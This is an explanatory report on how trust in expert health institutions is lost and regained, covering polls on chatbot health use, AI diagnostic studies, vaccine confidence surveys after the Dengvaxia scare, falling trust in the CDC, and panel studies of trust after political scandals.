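# How trust in expert institutions is lost and regained when AI delivers their advice

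## What is trust in an expert institution, and how does AI now come between experts and the public?

Most people cannot check the medical advice they follow. They take it largely because it comes from doctors, hospitals, drug regulators and public health agencies. This reliance can collapse, as it did in several countries where parents stopped vaccinating their children after a safety scare. In a safety scare, people publicly blame illness or death on a vaccine, whether or not the vaccine caused it. Some of those countries' vaccine programmes recovered within a few years, and others took much longer.

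Some expert advice now reaches the public through AI systems. A chatbot summarises an agency's guidance, a doctor drafts a reply with a language model, or a clinic puts an automated assistant on its website. This is AI-mediated advice, meaning expert advice that an AI system writes, checks, summarises or passes on before it reaches the person. AI systems make errors and people can manipulate them, so institutions can lose the public's trust in new ways. It is an open question whether the remedies that revived vaccine programmes would work when trust is lost this way.

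A patient who has just started weight-loss injections may feel a new pain in the upper stomach. The pain is usually a passing side effect, but occasionally it is the start of an inflamed pancreas, which needs hospital treatment. The patient cannot tell which it is, and reading the drug trials would not help much. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means having to rely on someone else's knowledge because one cannot judge the matter oneself.

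Institutional trust is the willingness to rely on an organisation's advice or decisions without checking them oneself. For example, a patient rings a clinic, a nurse says to wait three days, and the patient waits. The clinic's trustworthiness is how far it deserves that reliance, through its competence, honesty and goodwill.

People do not always notice how much they depend on experts. In a May poll of 2,480 US adults, the health policy research organisation KFF (2026) found that 80% felt confident they could tell true from false in health information from a doctor. It is hard to see how so many could do that, and more likely many of them trust their doctor and mistake that trust for knowledge. The share was 56% for health information from chatbots. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20% said AI-generated information in general was easy to verify.

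The patient can't judge the advice, so they have to judge the adviser. Researchers who study trust in organisations commonly divide the grounds for trust into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is whether the clinic knows what these injections can do to the pancreas. Integrity is whether its staff tell the truth and keep to the rules they claim to follow, for instance by admitting that they misjudged an earlier case. Benevolence is whether they want the patient to get well or mainly want to sell the next refill. An adviser can easily have some of these qualities and lack others. A kind and honest family doctor can be twenty years out of date, and a first-rate specialist can be in the pay of the manufacturer.

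Because of that last possibility, more trust is not always better. Suppose the clinic earns a commission on refills, and its staff habitually call every stomach pain a side effect. A patient who trusts the clinic stays home with a damaged pancreas, while a suspicious one goes to another hospital and gets treatment. If the clinic is good, the suspicious patient wastes a day or ends up with a worse provider. Trust helps people when the institution deserves it. A fall in trust, such as the one surveys show for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), may therefore be a loss or a sensible correction, depending on what the institution did. If the clinic wins patients back with an apology but keeps the commission, those patients are worse off than before.

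How much people say they trust an institution can differ from how they act, and both can differ from whether the institution deserves trust. A patient can tell a pollster that the clinic is hopeless and still go there because it is the only one in the county. Neither the poll answer nor the visit shows whether the clinic's advice is correct.

### Three ways AI gets into the conversation

Sometimes an institution's own AI answers on its behalf. For example, a patient types a symptom into a clinic's website, and an AI assistant replies that it is fine to wait. The patient takes this as the clinic's advice, and if it is wrong, the clinic will find it hard to blame the software.

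A human expert may also use AI in the background. The doctor enters the symptom and the patient's history into a model, reads the reply and phones the patient. The patient hears a familiar voice and may never learn that a model was involved. Researchers have run experiments to test how finding out affects the patient's trust in the doctor. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes a healthcare model that the company is building with the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, for use first within Mayo. Such a model could serve as the institution's own AI if patients use it directly, or as a background tool if staff do.

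In the remaining arrangement, a technology company runs an outside chatbot that the institution does not control. The chatbot may summarise the clinic's leaflet correctly, replace the phone call to the clinic, or contradict the nurse. The Associated Press (2026) interviewed Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who takes weight-loss injections and asks ChatGPT about symptoms instead of calling her doctor. "I use it for anything that I'm experiencing," Davis said.

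Responsibility is least clear when an outside chatbot relays an institution's advice. If the chatbot garbles a health agency's guidance, people may blame the AI company, the agency or AI in general. Losing trust in one person, system or institution because another failed is called spillover, and the agency could suffer it without having made any mistake.

### How many people ask AI about their health

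Nearly all the polling concerns chatbots that people consult on their own. American pollsters estimate that between a quarter and a third of adults do this for health, and their figures differ partly because they asked different questions. KFF (2026) asked about the past year in an earlier poll, while Gallup asked about the past 30 days in a survey behind West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI...* (2026). In the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) counted anyone who ever uses a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. In *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information*, Burke-Garcia (2025), at the research organisation NORC, reported how many had used AI for health information at least once.

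| Survey | When | What counted as use | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke-Garcia, for NORC | October 2025 | ever | 27% |
| West Health, with Gallup | October to December 2025 | in the past 30 days | about 25% |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, for Pew | June 2026 | ever, for any of eight reasons | 34% |

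Someone who asked a chatbot about a rash once last summer counts in KFF's past-year figure and in Pew's, but not in Gallup's. A question about use "at least monthly" measures habit, so it leaves that person out too. The answer options also affect the results. Pew gave chatbot users a list of purposes and asked whether they had "ever" used a chatbot for each one. Half said they had used one to work out what was causing symptoms (Pew Research Center, 2026). A list like that reminds people of uses they might otherwise forget. When Pew asked in October 2025 how often people use chatbots for health information, 7% said often or extremely often and 59% said never, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*. About a third of adults fall in between, so a headline could accurately report either that 7% use chatbots for health information often or that about four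 in ten use them for it at all.

Different time windows don't fully explain the differences between surveys. NORC found that 27% of respondents had ever used AI for health, which is oddly close to the quarter Gallup found had done so within a single month of the same autumn. Chance may explain some of this, since NORC interviewed 1,096 people and had a margin of error of about four points.

The rise in the use of AI for health information is clearer than its current level. KFF's monthly figure rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. NORC has since repeated its survey, and *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the largest increases among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users. All of these figures probably miss some people who get AI health information through search engines, which now put AI summaries above their results. In the past year, 68%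 of adults looked for health information through a search engine, according to KFF's survey.

KFF and Gallup report different levels of trust in AI health information, but Gallup offered a neutral answer and KFF counted "a fair amount" as trust. KFF found that 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trust it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Gallup found that 33% of recent users trust the information they got, 33% neither trust nor distrust it, and 34% distrust it. If everyone in Gallup's middle group had leaned towards trust, its figure would have been 66%, close to KFF's. We don't know how those people would have answered, but the comparison suggests that much of AI's support is lukewarm. Only 4% of Gallup's recent users strongly trust the accuracy of what they read. Pew found that 47% of users call the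 information extremely or very helpful, but this doesn't measure trust, since a person can find an answer helpful and still check it.

People generally trust AI less than their own doctor. Burke-Garcia reports that 6% of adults trust AI more than their own provider for health information and another 15% trust it just as much. Many people also doubt the benevolence of the companies that make AI. In a CNN poll that Good Morning America reported, 69% of Americans said they trust the developers of AI tools "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users. Many people apparently use chatbots for their ability despite doubting their makers' motives.

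Use is a poor measure of trust, since a third of the recent AI users Gallup surveyed distrust the information they went looking for. Money is part of the reason they use it anyway, as some cannot afford a doctor and have no one else to ask. Among recent users earning under $24,000 a year, 32% said they turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

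For health, what matters most is what people did after using AI. West Health reports that 84% of recent users still saw a provider, while 14% did not see one they otherwise would have seen, because of what the AI told them. It projects this to 14 million adults, but 14% of the 66 million recent users it estimates is about 9 million, and it does not explain the difference. KFF found a lower rate of follow-up, with 58% of those who used AI for physical health later following up with a doctor. But KFF did not ask whether the AI was the reason the others didn't, and many questions about physical health don't require a doctor.

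### How good the advice is

Whether the people who stayed at home made a mistake depends on how good the advice was, and the AI is not necessarily the weaker adviser. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Most medical AI produces a diagnosis from a patient's whole file at once, but MAI-DxO works in steps, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes. A coordinating program runs a simulated panel of clinical experts, which chooses what to ask about the patient's history, decides which examination findings matter, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as the results come in.

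The test has the same stepwise form. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary and must ask a separate model, which has the full case, for everything else. This is harder than diagnosing from a complete case report because the doctor or system has to think of the right questions.

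On these cases, MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The gap on ordinary cases matters more here than the gap on complex ones, because few people who consult a chatbot have a condition unusual enough for a medical journal.

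Other studies from 2026 mostly reach similar conclusions. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave o1, an OpenAI model that is already old, the records of real emergency patients, and it matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) describes a case in which the model correctly suspected that lupus, an autoimmune disease, had caused a patient's heart inflammation. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes such models as especially promising early in care, when information is scarce.

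Rao and colleagues, also at Harvard, got less favorable results. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models they tested were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms. That list is most of what someone at home with a stomach ache can get from a model. Newer models may well do better at it.

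Simulated cases leave out much of medical practice. Microsoft compared its system with physicians working alone, but a general physician would normally consult a specialist about a baffling patient. The study did not measure treatment or whether anyone got better. The simulated patient also has a complete file, while the real patient with stomach pain may forget to mention the injections. A chatbot also cannot press on the abdomen or draw blood.

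Journal cases involve patients who had something badly wrong with them, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a system can recognise when nothing is wrong. People who skip a visit on a chatbot's advice are relying on it to do exactly that. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 15% of US adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. The 14% in Gallup's survey who skipped a visit may have avoided a pointless trip or missed something serious, and nobody has yet followed them up to find out. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO, but has not given a start date. Researchers will compare the system's assessments with those that physicians reach independently.

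## What do ten years of vaccine confidence surveys show?

Polls about health chatbots go back only a few years, which is too short a time to watch trust collapse and recover. But researchers have surveyed people in most of the world's countries about vaccines since 2015, and a few of those countries had a safety scare between surveys.

These surveys measure vaccine confidence, the belief that vaccines are safe, effective and important. This differs from institutional trust, since a parent can have confidence in vaccines but distrust the agency that recommends them. It also differs from coverage, which is the share of eligible people who have received a vaccine.

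### How the Vaccine Confidence Index works

The Vaccine Confidence Project, a group at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, runs the main international series of surveys. *Measuring Vaccine Confidence* (Larson, Schulz and colleagues, 2015) introduced the group's Vaccine Confidence Index with results from Georgia, India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. Respondents say how far they agree with four statements: that vaccines are important for children to have, that they are safe, that they are effective, and that they are compatible with the respondent's beliefs. The possible answers are "strongly agree", "tend to agree", "tend to disagree", "strongly disagree" and "do not know".

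Polling firms usually survey about a thousand adults in each country, chosen to represent the whole population. With a sample of that size, chance alone can shift a result by about three percentage points either way, so a change of less than four or five points between two surveys is weak evidence that confidence has changed.

Measured confidence in vaccines depends heavily on which answers count as confident. In France in 2015, 41% of respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, according to *How COVID reshaped attitudes to vaccination* (Finnegan, 2025). *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* (de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues, 2020) estimated that only 9% strongly agreed. Most of the rest presumably tended to agree, so French confidence was 9% if only strong agreement counts and as much as 59% if weaker agreement is included. Our World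 in Data's *Share that agrees that vaccines are safe* (2025) includes weaker agreement.

De Figueiredo's team did not, because the surveys they combined offered different middle options. A 2018 survey by the health charity Wellcome, for example, let people answer "neither agree nor disagree", and in some countries more than half did, according to Our World in Data's *How many people support vaccination across the world?*. In that survey 33% of French respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, down from 41%, but some of the drop may come from doubters choosing the new middle option.

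The team combined 290 surveys, covering 284,381 people in 149 countries between 2015 and 2019. They kept the two extreme answers, which every survey offered, and merged everything in between into a third category. This assumes that people who strongly agree would say so whatever milder options they saw. The assumption is plausible, but the team acknowledge that it still needs testing.

The surveys took place at irregular dates, so the team used a statistical model to estimate opinion for dates without a survey. For each country and statement, the model assumes that the shares giving the three answers change smoothly over time and always add up to 100%. Many curves would fit a handful of surveys, so the software drew 10,000 plausible ones. The team used their average as the estimate and their spread as the measure of uncertainty, which grows further from a survey date.

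To test the model, the team repeatedly hid part of the data and had the model predict it. The predictions were off by about ten percentage points on average, which is more than confidence changed in many countries. Pollsters surveyed 67 of the 149 countries only once, so the trends for those countries come from the model's assumptions. The estimates are most useful for countries with several surveys and a large change, such as the Philippines.

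Each survey also samples different people, so the results can't show how many individuals changed their minds. If agreement falls from 60% to 50%, one person in ten may have lost confidence, or three in ten may have lost it while two in ten gained it. When confidence returns after a scare, an institution trying to win people back would want to know whether the frightened parents regained confidence or were replaced by younger parents who never heard about the scare.

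Researchers can tell these apart by using a panel, which means interviewing the same people each time. They have used panels to study political trust after scandals, but the Index doesn't have one. People drop out of panels, though, and those who have stopped trusting institutions may be the quickest to do so. Fresh samples at least reflect changes in the population.

### Up to 2019 and then down

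Before the pandemic, vaccine confidence rose in some countries and fell in others. De Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that between November 2015 and December 2019, confidence in the safety, importance and effectiveness of vaccines all fell in the Philippines, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Korea. In Indonesia, the share of people strongly agreeing that vaccines are safe dropped by 14 percentage points. The team attribute the drop partly to Muslim leaders who ruled that a measles vaccine contained ingredients from pigs and was forbidden. Over the same period, confidence rose on all three measures in France, India, Mexico, Poland, Romania and Thailand.

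In *Global vaccine confidence trends among adults above and below age 65*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared Index surveys from 2015, 2019 and 2022 in 90 countries. In most regions, confidence rose until 2019 and then fell. Latin America and the Caribbean was one exception. Confidence there had been falling but rose during the pandemic, as Joi (2025) describes in *Did the pandemic increase vaccine confidence?*. Fuqiang Cui, one of the study's lead authors, suggested to Joi that the region had so many COVID-19 deaths that people came to see vaccination as the way out of the pandemic.

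The largest survey since then is the Global Listening Project, which interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 70 countries in 2023. Finnegan reports that confidence had fallen in nine out of ten of them. In *Vaccine Skepticism Has Risen in the U.S.—And in Many Other Countries*, Yeyati Preiss compares recent Index figures with those of 2015 and finds that belief in vaccine safety has dropped by more than 20 points in Germany, Sweden, Morocco, Tunisia and South Korea. Because 2019 was a high point in most regions, a fall measured from that year will usually look steeper than one measured from 2015.

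*Vaccine confidence trends in 2026* (Karafillakis, 2026) reports that Europe has the lowest vaccine confidence of any region, with only 64% of Europeans agreeing that vaccines are safe. Within the European Union, adults under 35 lost confidence fastest between 2018 and 2022, while confidence among older people stayed fairly steady. Among those young adults, falling confidence correlated more strongly with low trust in government than with anything else the researchers measured.

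Heidi Larson, who directs the Vaccine Confidence Project, gave Finnegan several reasons for the fall. She said people in their forties and fifties who had never thought much about vaccines began looking them up online and found things that worried them. Many people also resented vaccine mandates, and some were suspicious of how quickly the vaccines were developed. The online explanation does not fit the European figures well, because middle-aged people were not the group that changed most there. Resentment of governments fits better, but nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

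Some of the decline may have little to do with vaccines. Gavi's *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* reports that across 108 countries surveyed by Wellcome, the share of people with at least some trust in science rose from 77% in 2018 to 80% in 2020, then fell to 72% in 2025. That is the same rise and fall on a smaller scale. "There isn't a crisis or a wholesale collapse," said Wellcome's Mark Henderson.

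The data are sparser after 2023. The Vaccine Confidence Project lists two sets of surveys for 2024, one covering 29 countries and the other eight African countries. The African surveys included more women than men by design. Changes in the global average since 2023 could therefore come from changes in who was surveyed.

### The Philippines after Dengvaxia

The clearest collapse in the Index came after an institution gave advice that turned out to be wrong for some children. In April 2016 the Philippine Department of Health began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine made by the French company Sanofi Pasteur. Dengue is a mosquito-borne disease, and a second infection tends to be worse than the first. In November 2017 Sanofi announced that the vaccine could make later dengue more severe in people who had never had the disease before vaccination. In these people the vaccine probably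 acts like a first infection, so their first real infection behaves like a second.

By then more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose. Most were not in the group at risk. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* cites an estimate that 80% to 85% of the targeted children had already had dengue, which would leave roughly 125,000 to 165,000 who had not. The vaccine gave the majority only partial protection, so some of them were bound to catch dengue anyway. When a vaccinated child fell ill or died, the parents could not tell whether the vaccine had caused it, failed to prevent it or had nothing to do with it. Much of the public and the media blamed the vaccine.

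The Philippine Department of Health suspended the programme. Larson told VOA, the US broadcaster, that most countries responded to Sanofi's announcement by updating guidelines and labels, but politicians in the Philippines used it to attack the previous government. Sanofi made the same announcement everywhere, so the way officials and politicians handled it must partly explain the size of the collapse in confidence in the Philippines.

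The share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% in 2015 to 21% in 2018, when Larson's team surveyed 1,500 people. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are effective fell from 82% to 22%. These statements are about vaccines in general, so a problem with one dengue vaccine had damaged confidence in the others too. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of caregivers in Cavite province, found that Filipino parents also trusted the government less afterwards.

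De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that the scare also appears to have reduced uptake of routine vaccines, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed. The scare was not the only cause, as Fortune points out, because Philippine vaccination coverage was already dangerously low before it.

Confidence had begun to return by the end of 2019. De Figueiredo's team estimate that the share strongly agreeing that vaccines are safe was then 23 points below its 2015 level. A useful way to compare recoveries is the recovered share, the part of a loss that people later regain:

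recovered share = (level after recovery − lowest level) ÷ (level before − lowest level)

Confidence in vaccine safety fell by 61 points and was later still 23 points below its starting level, so the recovered share is (61 − 23) ÷ 61, or about 62%. This figure is rough because it combines raw survey results with a model estimate. The model's range for the remaining loss is 6 to 40 points, so the recovered share could be anywhere from a third to nine-tenths. The team also describes the gains on safety and effectiveness as smaller than those on importance, so the true figure for safety may well be in the lower part of that range.

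*Vaccine confidence and potential implications for new tuberculosis vaccines* uses Index data from 2023 and puts the Philippines in a group of five countries with combined confidence scores between 84% and 92%. This score can't establish a full recovery, because it leaves out people who answered "do not know" and apparently includes milder agreement, so it can't be compared with the 82% who strongly agreed in 2015. Between the two surveys, the country also went through a long pandemic lockdown and a strict vaccine mandate. Philippine policymakers have been less optimistic than the 2023 score would suggest, and the "endless" recovery in the title of *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery* comes from their accounts.

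### The fall in trust in the CDC

In the United States, vaccine confidence has changed much less than trust in the CDC, the main agency that gives vaccine advice. In January 2026, KFF found that 47% of adults trusted the CDC a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable vaccine information. KFF's press release noted that 85% had trusted it in 2020, including 90% of Republicans.

The data don't fully support that comparison because KFF changed the question. It first asked about information on the coronavirus, then about COVID-19 vaccines, and finally about vaccines in general, according to its polling dashboard. *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust* (Hamel and Kearney, 2026) includes a warning about the wording under its chart of the trend. Someone could have trusted the CDC in 2020 to explain how the virus spread while doubting what it said about vaccines.

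The figures from September 2023 onward are easier to compare because they all concern vaccines. About four in ten Republicans trusted the CDC on vaccines in both September 2023 and January 2026. Among Democrats, trust fell from 88% in September 2023 to 64% in September 2025 and 55% in January 2026. KFF's results for Democrats have a margin of error of six points, so the last drop is only just larger than chance could produce, but the fall since 2023 is far too large to be chance.

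A second poll found a sharper fall. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026) and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, interviewed 2,205 adults in March and April 2026. Half said they trusted the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% in spring 2025. Trust had been around 75% for several years. Over the past year, it fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and from 77% to 47% among independents, but rose slightly among Republicans, from 63% to 67%.

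Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, objected to the order of the poll's questions. Just before asking about the CDC, the pollsters had asked two explicitly political questions about the periods before and during the Trump administration. *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (Grabenstein, 2026) reports her view that this order makes polarised answers more likely. A respondent who has just been thinking about Trump may answer the CDC question with an opinion of him.

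The two polls can be compared to see how much this might matter.

| Poll | Trust in the CDC for | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, January 2026 | reliable vaccine information | 47% | 55% | 46% | 43% |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, March to April 2026 | health recommendations | 50% | 34% | 47% | 67% |

KFF and Harvard found almost the same overall level of trust, but KFF found Democrats more trusting than Republicans, while Harvard found them only half as trusting as Republicans. A few weeks of news is unlikely to explain that. Harvard asked about health advice in general, which by then included new dietary guidelines that Republicans liked much more than Democrats did. It also counted people who lean towards a party as members of it. Still, the reversal is what we would expect if Jamieson's objection is right. The finding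 that about half of Americans trust the CDC looks fairly solid, though Annenberg's own poll in March put it nearer six in ten. The 34% figure for Democrats is much less certain.

In the Harvard poll, trust also fell in agencies that had not changed their leadership, from 80% to 66% for state health departments and from 82% to 70% for local ones. This looks like spillover from the loss of trust in the federal government.

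#### Were people wrong to lose trust?

The CDC has changed since 2023. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former anti-vaccine activist, now runs the department that oversees it. Yeyati Preiss reports that Kennedy instructed the agency to reverse its longstanding position, supported by decades of research, that vaccines do not cause autism. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the government also cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Kennedy predicted that this change would "rebuild trust in public health". Among people who had heard about it, 53% told KFF that it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14% said more.

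Most of these people cannot judge the evidence on a hepatitis B vaccine, but they can see that the CDC now disagrees with advisers it used to agree with. In Annenberg's poll, around three-quarters or more trusted the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American Medical Association and the American Heart Association. In the World Health Summit's *A Collective Statement on Confidence in Childhood Vaccination* (2026), scientific organisations from several continents also reaffirm that the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is safe. When an agency breaks with nearly everyone else in its field and offers no strong new evidence, it is sensible to rely on it less.

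Confidence in vaccines themselves also remained high, which suggests the public has not simply turned against expertise. In the Harvard poll, 89% said childhood vaccines are safe, down from 94% in 2021 and 2022. The share calling them "very safe" fell further, from 70% to 57%. Gallup's *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) reports that support for childhood vaccination has risen slightly but remains below the levels of earlier decades.

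Many people seem to follow their party in deciding whether to trust the CDC. If so, public trust is a poor guide to whether its advice is good. Republicans lost trust in the agency long before the new leadership arrived, and Democrats lost it afterwards. Only about half of adults had heard much about the new vaccine schedule, so many of those who stopped trusting the CDC cannot have been reacting to the schedule's details. Brian Castrucci, who heads the de Beaumont Foundation, thinks Republican support may fall again under a Democratic president.

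The fall in trust on childhood vaccines still looks mostly reasonable. The CDC's advice became less well supported by evidence, and people who distrusted it because their party did reached a sound conclusion by an unreliable method. Distrusting everything the CDC does would be a mistake. The agency still recommends the MMR and polio vaccines for all children, and a parent who rejected that advice because of who runs the department would put their child at risk. Restoring trust in the CDC without changing its advice would also do harm, as with the clinic that apologises but keeps its commission.

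### When confidence and coverage part ways

In 2015, 41% of French adults doubted vaccine safety, yet well over 90% of French infants were receiving the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Some of this vaccination was compulsory, since French law required it for diphtheria, tetanus and polio. Some parents may also have had doubts but followed their family doctor's advice anyway, or worried about one new vaccine while answering a question about all of them.

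France is an extreme case, but the link between confidence and vaccination is weak worldwide too. De Figueiredo and colleagues compared confidence in each country with the share of parents who said they had vaccinated a child. The correlations were 0.28 each for belief in vaccines' safety and effectiveness, and 0.45 for belief in their importance, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even belief in importance accounts for only about a fifth of the differences in vaccination between countries. It makes sense that importance matters most, because parents may accept a small risk to prevent a disease they fear.

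The measure of vaccination was crude, however, because it counted parents whose children had ever received any childhood vaccine. A parent who accepted the polio vaccine but refused the measles vaccine counted as vaccinating. According to Wellcome, 92% of parents worldwide said yes, which leaves little variation for confidence to explain. A better measure might show a stronger link. When the team compared people within each country, they found that in 66 countries more confident people were more likely to have vaccinated their children.

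*Global socioeconomic inequalities in vaccination coverage, supply, and confidence* reports that richer countries tend to have lower confidence. But these countries also have clinics, stable funding and sometimes legal requirements to vaccinate. Bulgaria, Hungary and Latvia are among the world's most sceptical countries but keep coverage above 90% with mandates, according to Yeyati Preiss. In Sudan and Venezuela, conflict and crisis have reduced coverage. Even parents who trust vaccines can't get their children vaccinated if the clinic has none.

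High coverage can therefore hide a loss of confidence for years. In Austria, confidence fell by 15 points between 2015 and 2023, and coverage with three doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine fell from 93% in 2015 to 85% in 2024. In Romania, coverage fell from 89% to 79%. The timing does not prove that doubt caused the decline, since the pandemic also disrupted vaccination. But confidence has fallen fastest among Europeans under 35, many of whom have not yet had to decide whether to vaccinate a child.

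## How far does trust fall after a scandal, how long does it stay down, and is deception worse than error?

Unlike the researchers who track vaccine confidence, political scientists have long used panels, in which they ask the same people the same questions for years. But they mostly ask about governments and parliaments, and their results may not carry over fully to health agencies, because people can manage day to day without trusting any politician, while a patient with a new pain has to rely on somebody.

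### How much trust moves in ordinary times

In the Swiss Household Panel, people rated their trust in the federal government from 0 to 10 in 14 rounds of interviews over 19 years. Between the first round and the last, 58% of them changed their rating by one point or less. Trust was nearly as steady in Britain, where 73% of people changed their rating of trust in members of parliament by at most one step over six years that included the Brexit referendum and three general elections.

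Most of the change in people's answers also appeared early. At the second Swiss interview, 64% of people were within one point of their first answer, and 19 years later the share was only slightly lower. If people had been drifting away from their old opinions, that share should have fallen much further. A lot of the change is probably noise, since someone whose opinion hasn't changed may answer 5 one year and 6 the next.

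This measure can miss a large drop in trust. If a scandal lowered every Swiss person's trust by exactly one point, all of them would count as stable, yet the national average would have fallen by a full point, which is more than the scandals described below caused.

Some events change trust in the short run. When a Dutch voter's preferred party drops out of government after an election, the voter's trust falls by about one point on an 11-point scale. The gap in trust between supporters of winning and losing parties closes after about a year.

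Young people's trust is much less steady. An American panel study interviewed people in 1965, when they were 18 or 19, and again in 1982 and 1997. Their trust in the government changed a great deal between the first two interviews and much less between the last two. Trust in government was changing across the whole country between 1965 and 1982, so age can't explain all of the difference. But in the Swiss panel, too, trust changed more among people who joined before the age of 25 than among those who joined later, and it changed most among those who joined before 16.

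### The first weeks after a scandal

Researchers need to know what people thought just before a scandal broke to isolate its effect. In Spain, interviewers for the European Social Survey happened to have been at work for eight days when, on 31 January 2013, the newspaper *El País* published accounts kept by Luis Bárcenas, the treasurer of the governing People's Party. The accounts indicated that the party had taken illegal donations and used them to pay cash bonuses to its senior members.

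Interview dates depended mostly on chance, so the answers people gave before the news can be used to estimate what the others would have said without it. The 230 people interviewed earlier rated their trust in politicians at 2.3 out of 10 on average, and the 1,198 interviewed over the following four weeks rated it at 1.8. After adjusting for age, education, work, region and past vote, the drop was 0.45 points, about a fifth of Spaniards' already low trust in politicians. People who had voted for the People's Party lost about as much trust as everyone else, whereas Americans' trust in the CDC varies with their party.

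The drop was largest among people interviewed in the first week, at 0.50 points. It shrinks to 0.32 and is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes everyone interviewed up to 12 May. That figure still includes people from the first weeks, so the drop among those interviewed in April and May must have been smaller still. More than a third of the lost trust had therefore returned within about three months, and perhaps nearly all of it. However, the group interviewed before the news was small, and some of them had probably already lost a little trust because another newspaper had run a story about Bárcenas on 18 January. If so, the true drop was larger.

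A loss of trust in the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, did not fade in the same way. In February 2018 the Commission's president promoted a close ally, Martin Selmayr, twice in one day, the second time to the top post in its civil service. The EU ombudsman later found that the Commission had broken the rules on appointments. In *How political malpractice affects trust in EU institutions*, Van Elsas, Brosius and colleagues (2020) used a panel of 2,153 Dutch people who rated their trust in the Commission in January, before the promotion, and again in March and June.

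In March, trust in the Commission, on a scale from 1 to 7 and adjusted for January ratings, averaged 3.4 among people who were fully aware of the affair, 3.6 among those who had never heard of it and 3.7 among those who had vaguely heard of it. In June the figures were 3.2, 3.4 and 3.5, so the gap was as wide as before. People who knew about the affair blamed the Commission, and their trust in the European Parliament and the Dutch parliament did not fall measurably.

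This comparison is weaker than the Spanish one, because nobody assigned people to hear about Selmayr. Those who heard about him were more interested in politics and read more news, and they may have had other reasons to think worse of the Commission that spring. Many of them had also watched a popular satirical programme make fun of the appointment. Van Elsas and colleagues adjusted for political interest and news habits, but they could not adjust for every such difference.

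Trust can also stay low because the scandal leaves the institution in a worse state. In *Trust no more?*, Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro (2018) studied corruption scandals in Spanish local government. People's perception of how corrupt their politicians were gradually returned to its earlier level, but their trust in those politicians took longer to recover. They attribute this to the scandals' side effects, such as divided councils and strained budgets. If they are right, residents now distrusted the council because it governed badly, no longer because of the scandal itself, and an apology for the corruption would not have helped much.

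### Losses that last for decades

A corruption scandal in Italy may have lowered some people's trust for 25 years. Between 1992 and 1994, the "Clean Hands" investigation found that political parties had been selling public contracts for illegal funds. Prosecutors charged about 23% of the members of parliament, and the two main governing parties dissolved. In *Never Forget the First Time*, Aassve, Daniele and Le Moglie (2018) asked whether the scandal had a lasting effect on trust among Italians who first voted at its height, in the election of March 1994.

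In a 2017 survey of 1,442 Italians, people born in 1975 and 1976 trusted the government 0.84 points less than other Italians did on a scale from 0 to 10, parliament 0.49 points less and civil servants 0.43 points less. These gaps, 25 years after the scandal, were about as large as the drop in Spain in the week after the Bárcenas story, or larger. The group's trust in the police, the media and other people did not clearly differ from that of other Italians, which is what we would expect if a scandal about politicians caused the gaps.

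This result calls for caution, partly because two birth years in a survey of that size probably include fewer than a hundred people. Before adjusting for income, family and other characteristics, only the gap in trust in government was larger than chance would easily produce. The explanation about first-time voters also fits the data poorly. Italians born between April and December 1974 also first voted in 1994 but showed no loss of trust. Those born between April and December 1976 were too young to vote in that election, yet showed almost as large a loss as those who could. Aassve and colleagues suggest that these teenagers picked up the mood from slightly older friends, but it is hard to see why the 1974 group would have escaped it.

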